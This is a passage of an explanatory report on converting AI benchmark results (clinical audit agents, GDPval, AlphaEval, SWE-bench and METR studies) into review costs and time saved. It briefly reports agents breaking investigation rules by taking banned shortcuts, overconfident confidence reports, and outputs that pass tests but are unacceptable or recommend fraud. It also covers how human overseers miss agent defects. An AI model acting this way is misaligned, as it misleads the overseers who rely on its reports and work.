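| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |

The main result is that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed in accuracy by 0.3 points, but people had to review 147 of the 375 unseen cases with GPT-5.4 and only 111 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 required less review because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

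This pair illustrates the point more clearly than the full data do. Chatrath and colleagues picked it because the two agents had similar accuracy but different confidence signals on the first half of the cases. Their breakdown by verdict implies that on the second half, Sonnet 5 was 75.2% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 69.3% accurate. Over all 750 cases, the gap is nearly 3 points, not 0.3. The comparison of review rates still holds because the researchers chose the thresholds while the two agents were similarly accurate. But the difference in estimated reliability partly reflects a difference in accuracy.

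Other rows show how a single review rate can mislead. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate and an estimated reliability just above the target, but with 375 cases the true figure could easily be below it. Better reviewers wouldn't help, because they would see only 11% of its cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence levels on the first half, so it had few possible thresholds, and none short of full review met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence signal, yet needed nearly twice as many reviews because its nearest usable threshold gave 87% reliability when the target was 76%.

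Across the 16 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the confidence signal was −0.12. With so few agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4, so a buyer can't infer either measure from the other and has to check both.

The agents were also overconfident. They gave their "no" verdicts an average confidence of 89%, but only 66% were right. Their "medically ambiguous" verdicts averaged 80% confidence and were right 34% of the time. A confidence threshold can work without good calibration, as long as higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

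The type of verdict can also help decide which cases need review. Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sends every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person and applies the threshold only to the rest. The rule needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9% against 53.0%), though they had expected it to waste reviews. The agents were right in only about half of those two kinds of verdict, which explains the result.

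How the organisation defines a correct audit matters more. In 22% of runs the agent broke a rule for sound investigation, such as a ban on a particular shortcut, though it sometimes still reached the right verdict. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate over all targets from 53% to 70%. Under this stricter definition, Sonnet 5 needed a review rate of 41.6% to meet the 76% target, and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%.

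### The assumption that reviewers are 90% right

The researchers repeated the procedure with other values for the reviewers' accuracy. The table shows the review rates for the 76% target and the average over all 16 agents and 31 targets.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Average, all agents and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
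| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The difference between the two agents almost disappears with perfect reviewers but grows to 27 points with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. A good confidence signal therefore helps organisations most when their reviewers make many mistakes.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculate a break-even reviewer accuracy, the lowest at which an agent still qualifies with the threshold already chosen. It is 68% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital using Luna would therefore have a margin of only one percentage point if its reviewers were less accurate than the assumed 90%.

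Reviewers' accuracy may not be constant, because the cases sent to review are the ones that were hard for the agent, and they may be hard for people too. On the unseen half, Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of the cases above its threshold but in only about 55% of those below it. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may change with the threshold.

If clinicians get 90% of these audits right, a hospital that now uses clinicians would be accepting a lower standard with the 76% target in exchange for less work. With Sonnet 5, its accuracy would drop from 90% to an estimated 86%, and clinicians would do about 70% fewer reviews. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a wrong audit, which the study doesn't estimate.

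Xue, Chatrath and Zhu's *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement of the study, lists as one of its three main findings that reliability can't exceed the reviewers' own accuracy. This limit holds for the agents in the study because none of them was 90% accurate even on the cases where its confidence was highest. It doesn't hold in general, since in the earlier example the reviewers were 90% accurate and reliability was 93%.

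The announcement adds that every agent needs full review at a target of about 85%. This is largely due to the 5-point margin. To meet an 85% target, an agent must reach 90% on the first half, which is the reviewers' assumed accuracy, so they have to review nearly every case. Yet Sonnet 5's estimated reliability on the unseen cases was 85.6% with a review rate of 29.6%. More test cases would narrow the confidence intervals and allow a smaller margin, so a hospital could cut its review rate by paying for a larger test instead of a better agent.

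### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A reviewer who knows that the AI is usually right has less reason to check it carefully, so h may fall as the agent improves. Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each had a right answer.

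Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The table shows results for the other 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Share of its advice that recruiters followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
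|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is less conclusive. They were one point more accurate, which could easily be luck (p = 0.52). Their lead was clearer on a 10-point scale that also took account of how sure they were (p ≈ 0.05). Most of the benefit of the weaker AI came from more experienced recruiters.

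A popular account of the experiment goes beyond the data. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those without AI, although that gain could also be due to chance.

For an organisation setting a reliability target, the most useful result in the table is that recruiters who could overrule the 85% AI scored 74%, though Dell'Acqua doesn't stress it. The AI would have scored 85% if nobody had reviewed its advice. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right went against it 15% of the time. In the terms of the formula, h was lower than a, so human review reduced the score by about 11 points.

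The READY arrangement might keep reviewers more alert, because they would see only doubtful cases. Sonnet 5 was wrong in about 45% of the cases below its threshold, while the recruiters' better AI was wrong in about 15% of applications, so READY's reviewers would have more reason to keep looking for mistakes. Nobody has tested this with READY's clinical audits, and the reviewers' accuracy there is still an assumption.

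### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied the same division of work mathematically. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or does the task again at some cost. The person should accept it when the AI's confidence is at least

reviewer accuracy − cost of a review / cost of a mistake,

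where the cost of a mistake is the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. With $30 reviews and 98% accurate reviewers, the threshold is 88% if a mistake costs $300 and 97% if it costs $3,000.

An organisation that knows its costs can use this rule instead of a reliability target. But like the bank's one-in-six rule, it requires calibrated confidence. A hospital that took a stated confidence of 89% at face value would accept many "no" verdicts that are right only two-thirds of the time.

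In this model, the AI's accuracy on a case doesn't matter if the person redoes it. An AI that is excellent on the cases people accept and poor on the ones they redo can therefore give the team a higher payoff than one with higher overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trained AI models to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. On one synthetic dataset, this lowered a simple model's accuracy by 16.5 points but raised the team's payoff from 0.593 to 0.654, where a correct decision that needs no human work is worth 1.

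The method didn't carry over to real data. Bansal and colleagues tried it with two kinds of model on records of consumer credit, loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected payoff, calculated from the models' own probabilities, usually rose, but the payoff from the actual decisions fell in all eight comparisons. So the paper shows that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, but it doesn't show that training for teamwork finds a better one.

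It also describes a credit model with 73% accuracy that left the team with an expected payoff of 0.487, slightly worse than the 0.5 that people would have earned by ignoring it. All of these tests used a simulated person instead of real people. The simulated person is always rational, trusts the AI's confidence completely and is equally accurate on every case, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

### People checking newer AI agents

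Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The recruiters' results fit this pattern, because their AI scored higher alone than with them.

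Teams did better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. A confidence threshold is one way to divide it. Dividing the work may not be why the teams did better, since those experiments may differ from the others in many ways. Results also varied widely between studies.

Better review tools may save reviewers time without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants who read a log of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Such an interface shortens each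 review but leaves h in the formula unchanged.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks.

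*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which an AI flags US food-benefit payments that may be wrong and a person tries to correct them. Its standard assumptions are that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If people review only flagged cases, they fix 64% of detectable errors (80% × 80%). Lowering either figure to 60% reduces that share to 48%, and in either case 17 jurisdictions can still meet their error target. Spending on better reviewers can therefore bring the same improvement as spending on a better AI. Adding ordinary review of some unflagged cases raises the number of jurisdictions that can meet their target to 24 or 25.

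An organisation can measure its reviewers' accuracy by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. A small test can be enough, but its size limits which agents the organisation can safely use. If reviewers get 90 of 100 such cases right, their true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%. The low end of that range is enough for GPT-5.4, which qualifies in the READY study with reviewers who are 80.5% accurate, but not for GPT-5.6 Luna, which needs 89%.

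## From win rate to hours saved in office work

A clinical audit can have a correct verdict to compare with the agent's, but much office work has no single right answer. Two good lawyers will write different memos from the same file. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval therefore replaces accuracy with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's. The paper that introduced GDPval also converts the win rate into hours and dollars.

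### How experts grade the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert from the same occupation ranks the professional's version against the model's without being told which is which. For each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, each model produced three versions, and three experts graded each version.

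Unlike a plain accuracy figure, the score includes a human baseline. Grading still depends on judgement, and two experts agreed on which version was better only 71% of the time. Some experts may also have recognised the AI's work, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original tests, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The break-even win rate, at which a model becomes useful, is much lower than 50%.

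### From win rate to time

Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, checks the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the win rate and H is the time the expert would take alone. In OpenAI's data R averages 109 minutes and H averages 404 minutes. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes.

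Using the model saves time if this total is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R) / H.

The break-even win rate is 109/404, or 27%, if we ignore the few minutes the model takes, and 28% for GPT-5 if we include them. Measured in money, it is about 24%, because an average review costs $86 and the expert's own work costs $361. Like a restaurant's break-even accuracy, the figure depends on costs, not on parity.

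The table shows how many times faster the work becomes under three ways of using each model.

| Model | Win rate | Nobody checks | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, an average task takes 464 minutes, an hour longer than without AI. With GPT-5, it takes 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes. The 90× figure measures only how quickly GPT-5 produces output, and experts rated that output lower than the professional's work in 61% of cases.

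Each extra percentage point of win rate saves about 4 minutes a task. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt that told it to check its work and formatting. By the formula, that prompt would save about another 20 minutes a task, nearly half of what GPT-5 saved without it.

The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough. For n attempts, the expected time is

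time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The first part is the time spent generating and reviewing versions, and the second is the chance that all n fail, multiplied by the time to do the task by hand. As the number of attempts grows, the total time approaches (M + R)/w, which is 291 minutes for GPT-5. The break-even win rate is the same as for a single attempt, so if trying a model once takes longer on average than doing the task by hand, allowing more attempts increases the time lost.

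This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the time saved, because an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and review the next version faster. The formula could also overstate the time saved, since a task the model has failed once is probably a hard one. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second attempt would then never succeed, and the average task would take 429 minutes, longer than without AI.

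### Review time at higher win rates

Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, and the best model in OpenAI's later results had a win rate of roughly 74%, counting ties. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The table applies the formula to a range of win rates, keeping the model's time at 4.5 minutes and the review time at 109 minutes.

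| Win rate | Minutes per task, one attempt | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts | Review as a share of the time, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12× | 1.39× | 30% |
| 50% | 316 | 1.28× | 1.78× | 35% |
| 74% | 219 | 1.85× | 2.63× | 50% |
| 90% | 154 | 2.63× | 3.20× | 71% |
| 100% | 114 | 3.56× | 3.56× | 96% |

The calculated speed-up depends on whether the win rate includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often experts rate the model's work better, which would leave ties out. But the news site CoinGeek gives GPT-5's wins and ties together as 38.8%, almost exactly the 39.0% in the paper's speed table, so that table probably includes ties. According to the research group Epoch AI, the public leaderboard lists wins alone and wins plus ties separately. Wins plus ties is the better input for the time formula, because nobody needs to redo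 work that is as good as a professional's. If 10 of the 74 points were ties, a firm that left them out would calculate a speed-up of 1.56× instead of 1.85×.

Even a model that never lost would make the work only about 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each result. At a 74% win rate, halving either the review time or the losses saves a little over 50 minutes a task. At 90%, halving the review time saves 54 minutes, but halving the losses saves only 20. At that win rate, a firm gains more from quicker checking, or from checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong, than from a better model.

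The 109 minutes may not be typical of real checking. OpenAI measured how long graders took to compare two or more versions and explain their choice, which could take longer than reading one document. But the graders also had a professional's version to compare with the model's, which could have made checking faster, and people checking AI work normally don't have one.

### What the time formula leaves out

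**Which tasks the model wins.** Win rates are highest on tasks that take under two hours and fall as tasks get longer, but the calculation multiplies an average win rate by an average task length. Suppose the model wins 60% of a firm's 1-hour tasks and 20% of its 12-hour tasks, and the firm has equal numbers of each. Multiplying the averages (40% and 390 minutes) gives 156 minutes of expert work avoided per task. The true figure is 90 minutes, which is less than the average review takes.

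**How bad the losses are.** OpenAI had other experts grade a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's.

- About 48% were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version.
- About 26% were bad and not fit for use.
- About 23% were, in the new graders' opinion, better than the professional's version.
- About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

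The formula assumes that the expert starts again after every loss. A firm that accepted any adequate work would redo only about 18% of GPT-5's outputs, and its speed-up would be 2.2× instead of 1.12×. Many losing outputs also need only a repair. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report broken formatting in 5.1% of GPT-5's outputs and factual errors in 2.2%. Fixing a layout rarely takes the seven hours needed to redo the task.

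Catastrophic outputs, however, reduce the savings. They make up about 1.8% of everything GPT-5 produced, or one task in 55. With review, GPT-5 saves about $54 a task. If reviewers caught nine in ten of these outputs (an invented figure), one would get through in about every 550 tasks, and the saving would disappear if each cost the firm more than about $30,000. A loss that large is plausible for a wrong diagnosis but unlikely for an insulted customer. The formula also assumes that reviewers can tell good work from bad, but they may not always be able to, as with the recruiters who overruled a more accurate AI.

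GDPval's requests contain everything the model needs, which is rare in an office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. An expert can supply those details, but the formula has no term for the time this takes. With GPT-5, 44 minutes spent writing the instructions would use up the whole saving.

The experts estimated how long their own tasks took, and colleagues checked the estimates. If they overstated the time by a quarter, the break-even win rate rises to 35% and GPT-5's speed-up shrinks to 1.04×. The paper also gives two different averages for the same 220 tasks. Its speed calculation uses 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, but its summary reports 9.5 hours. Using 9.5 hours, the break-even win rate falls to 20% and GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.24×.

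Some omissions work against the AI. Managers also review what people write, and a professional's version can be poor too. The formula counts neither.

### Dollar values in AlphaEval

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts benchmark scores into dollar values. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies that use AI agents in their business, and include screening CVs, writing investment research and choosing parts within a budget. Lu and colleagues estimate that people would need 2,420 hours to do these tasks, at a cost of $154,000 to $231,000. They tested 14 combinations of an AI model and the agent software that runs it. For each combination, they multiplied the score in each of six fields by the cost of the human work in that field, then added up the results.

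| Agent software and model | Average score (out of 100) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | $110,000–165,000 |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.2 | 54.9 | $97,000–145,000 |
| Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | $86,000–129,000 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | $89,000–133,000 |
| Codex, GLM-5 | 49.9 | $85,000–128,000 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax M2.5 | 40.9 | $70,000–105,000 |

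The average score gives each field equal weight, but human work costs more in some fields than in others, so equal gains in score can be worth very different amounts. Copilot with GPT-5.2 scores 1.5 points more than Codex with Opus 4.6 and is worth at least $11,000 more. Codex with Opus 4.6 scores 3.6 points more than Codex with GLM-5 but is worth only about $1,000 more. Lu and colleagues highlight that Gemini 3 Pro scores lower than Codex with Opus 4.6 but is worth more. The difference in worth is only about $3,000, and they repeated the test only for the best combination, so it could be chance.

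A bigger weakness is that the method gives credit for partial success. An agent that scores 39 out of 100 at screening CVs, about the best result in that field, is credited with 39% of the recruiter's cost. But a recruiter who can't trust the shortlist has to read all the CVs again, so the agent may have saved nothing. GDPval's formula is stricter because it counts no time saved when an output loses.

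AlphaEval also doesn't subtract the cost of review. If review took 27% of expert time, as in GDPval, it would cost $42,000 to $62,000 over the 94 tasks. The best combination would then be worth about $68,000 to $103,000 and the worst $28,000 to $43,000. The best is worth about 1.6 times as much as the worst before subtracting the cost of review, and 2.4 times as much after.

Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that a new model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it. Several of the companies that supplied tasks raised their standards as the agents improved, so a score that satisfied them at the start might not have satisfied them later.

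### Net value at a bank

Banks and other regulated firms have costs that neither benchmark includes. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid propose adding up the whole effect of automating a piece of work:

net value = labour saved + errors avoided + extra revenue − computing − tools − oversight − expected loss

Oversight means approvals, audits and handling exceptions. Expected loss covers harmful mistakes, such as an agent changing a record it shouldn't. The three calculations cover different items.

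| Item | GDPval | AlphaEval | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time saved | Only if the output is good enough | In proportion to the score | Yes |
| Cost of running the AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost of checking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Errors avoided and extra revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Expected loss from errors | No | No | Yes |

Based on GDPval's figures, a model with a 74% win rate saves an average of $267 of expert time per task. Subtracting $86 for review and about $1 for computing leaves $180. Suppose reviewers miss a mistake in one task in 1,000, and each missed mistake costs the bank $100,000. The expected loss is $100 per task, which reduces the net value to $80. At two tasks in 1,000, the bank loses an average of $20 per task. Only mistakes that staff would not have made anyway should count, so the bank also needs to know how often staff make them without the model.

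Ali and colleagues write that oversight and expected loss often dominate the sum in financial services, but they give no figures for this and call the sum a hypothesis. Their evidence is about how a global bank compared ten agent platforms, mostly from sales demonstrations. A panel scored nine abilities separately, but the scores rose and fell together so closely that the panel was probably rating its overall impression. The bank had not measured any of the terms in the sum, and Ali and colleagues say that measuring them requires a pilot.

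### Measuring hours saved at work

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) offers an indirect check on GDPval. It finds that larger gains on the benchmark go with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. With so few departments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks don't account for everything that affects use.

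Usage is also a poor substitute for hours saved. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much of the output people read or how long reading it took. The share of individual users who asked OpenAI's Codex agent for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. This is evidence that people now delegate longer tasks, but not of how much time they spend on instructions and corrections. For this reason, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Work Agents* against treating the hours a task would take a person as its economic return.

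Asking workers is easier, and in OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) they report measurable value from AI. But people can misjudge their own speed. In one trial, programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, use that trial to argue that organisations must measure benchmark ability, time saved and business value separately. They add that workers may shift towards tasks that AI makes quicker. An analyst might produce five reports in the time one used to take, but the company gains little if nobody needed the other four.

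A company can measure the time saved directly by randomly choosing which tasks staff do with AI, then recording all the time spent on each task, including instructions, checking and redoing work. Because task lengths in GDPval vary widely, detecting the 11% saving the formula predicts for GPT-5 would take roughly 2,700 tasks with AI and 2,700 without. Detecting the 46% saving it predicts for a model with a 74% win rate would take only about 160 of each. Estimating the length of every task before choosing which ones to do with AI would reduce the number of tasks needed in both cases.

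## From passing tests to released software in AI coding

Programming leaves a record at every stage, so researchers can trace the effect of AI from a benchmark score to the number of people who use the finished program. New code has to pass tests and get someone's approval. The team then merges it into the main copy of the program and releases a new version, which people may or may not use. AI's measured effect gets smaller at almost every stage.

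### How SWE-bench scores a coding agent

SWE-bench tests AI agents on real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A programmer has already fixed each issue. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before that fix, and writes its own. A program then runs tests on the result, including tests that came with the human fix. The agent's score is the share of issues for which its code passes, and nobody reads the code. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues from 12 projects. People screened the issues to remove those whose tests would reject valid fixes.

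Such tests can still be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write them to check one specific change, so they may fail a different but equally good solution. They can also be too lenient and pass code that the project would not accept.

### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the issues, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human fixes. METR didn't tell them who had written each fix.

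The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore reports each model's result as a percentage of this 68% baseline, so a model whose fixes the maintainers would accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' fixes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the models' fixes. The maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the AI fixes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

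METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes, even after allowing for maintainers' inconsistency. That share is uncertain because the baseline rests on only 47 fixes. Maintainers would plausibly accept between 54% and 80% of human fixes in the long run, so the adjusted rejection rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

The maintainers rejected fixes that had passed the tests mainly because the code was of poor quality (for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions), broke other parts of the program, or did not solve the original problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share that maintainers would merge barely rose. Many fixes that would once have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for poor code quality.

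The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better. Even so, a company that required maintainers to approve 80% of a later model's fixes would be demanding a higher approval rate than the human fixes achieved.

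### Measuring programmers' speed

A fix that a maintainer would reject can still save time as a first draft. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, of whether AI tools save time in practice. The 16 developers in the trial completed 246 tasks of about two hours each on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years.

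The developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can increase the number of lines of code or changes a programmer produces without increasing the work done.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. The best models of the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a manager relying on the benchmark would probably have expected large savings too.

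That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in a February 2026 update. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

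METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. As in office work, people may have shifted towards less important tasks that AI makes quick. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey.

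The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task. In this pilot from November, they had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not compare either model with working without AI.

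METR has also studied a whole company, spending 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the findings.

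### More code and slightly more software

Faster programming should lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tests this using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier.

The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. Supervised agents edit code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work alone on a task and submit the result. A commit is a saved batch of related edits, and a pull request is a proposed change that someone else normally reviews before merging.

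| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The 30% may be too low, because Demirer and colleagues could not measure how much autonomous agents contributed to releases and counted it as zero. A release can also contain more than it used to. A team that publishes a new version every month would show no increase even if each version had twice as many new features.

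The 180% figure, on the other hand, may be too high, because developers often adopt a new tool when they are busy. After adopting Docker, a programming tool without AI, developers made 23% more commits in the long run. That is far less than the rise after adopting AI agents, but being busy at the time of adoption could account for part of that rise.

The final stage is people using the released software. Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps released each month in several app stores, and the ratings or downloads those apps received in their first three months. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps did not rise in any store with usage data. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

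The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where AI-written code may be most valuable.

### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

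Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of changes that the company later reverted (undid) also rose, but more slowly than the total number of changes, so the share reverted did not rise.

Although a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, they don't seem to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The whole doubling can't be attributed to AI, either. He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and estimate a gain of about 1.5 times. Everyone's output also rose in early 2026, and the data don't show how much of that was due to AI.

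These results are compatible with those of Demirer and colleagues, because the two studies measured different stages. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which rose by 150% in the GitHub study, more than at the company. They had no data on releases or customers' use of the software. A low revert share shows that the company kept the changes, but it doesn't measure whether customers wanted them, since software that nobody uses may never need a revert.

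The company also removed a bottleneck in code review that would have limited how many changes it merged. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company handled the difference mainly with automated reviewers, which looked at 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% after it. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company's target did not measure any of these changes in pull requests or review.

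### When only one stage gets faster

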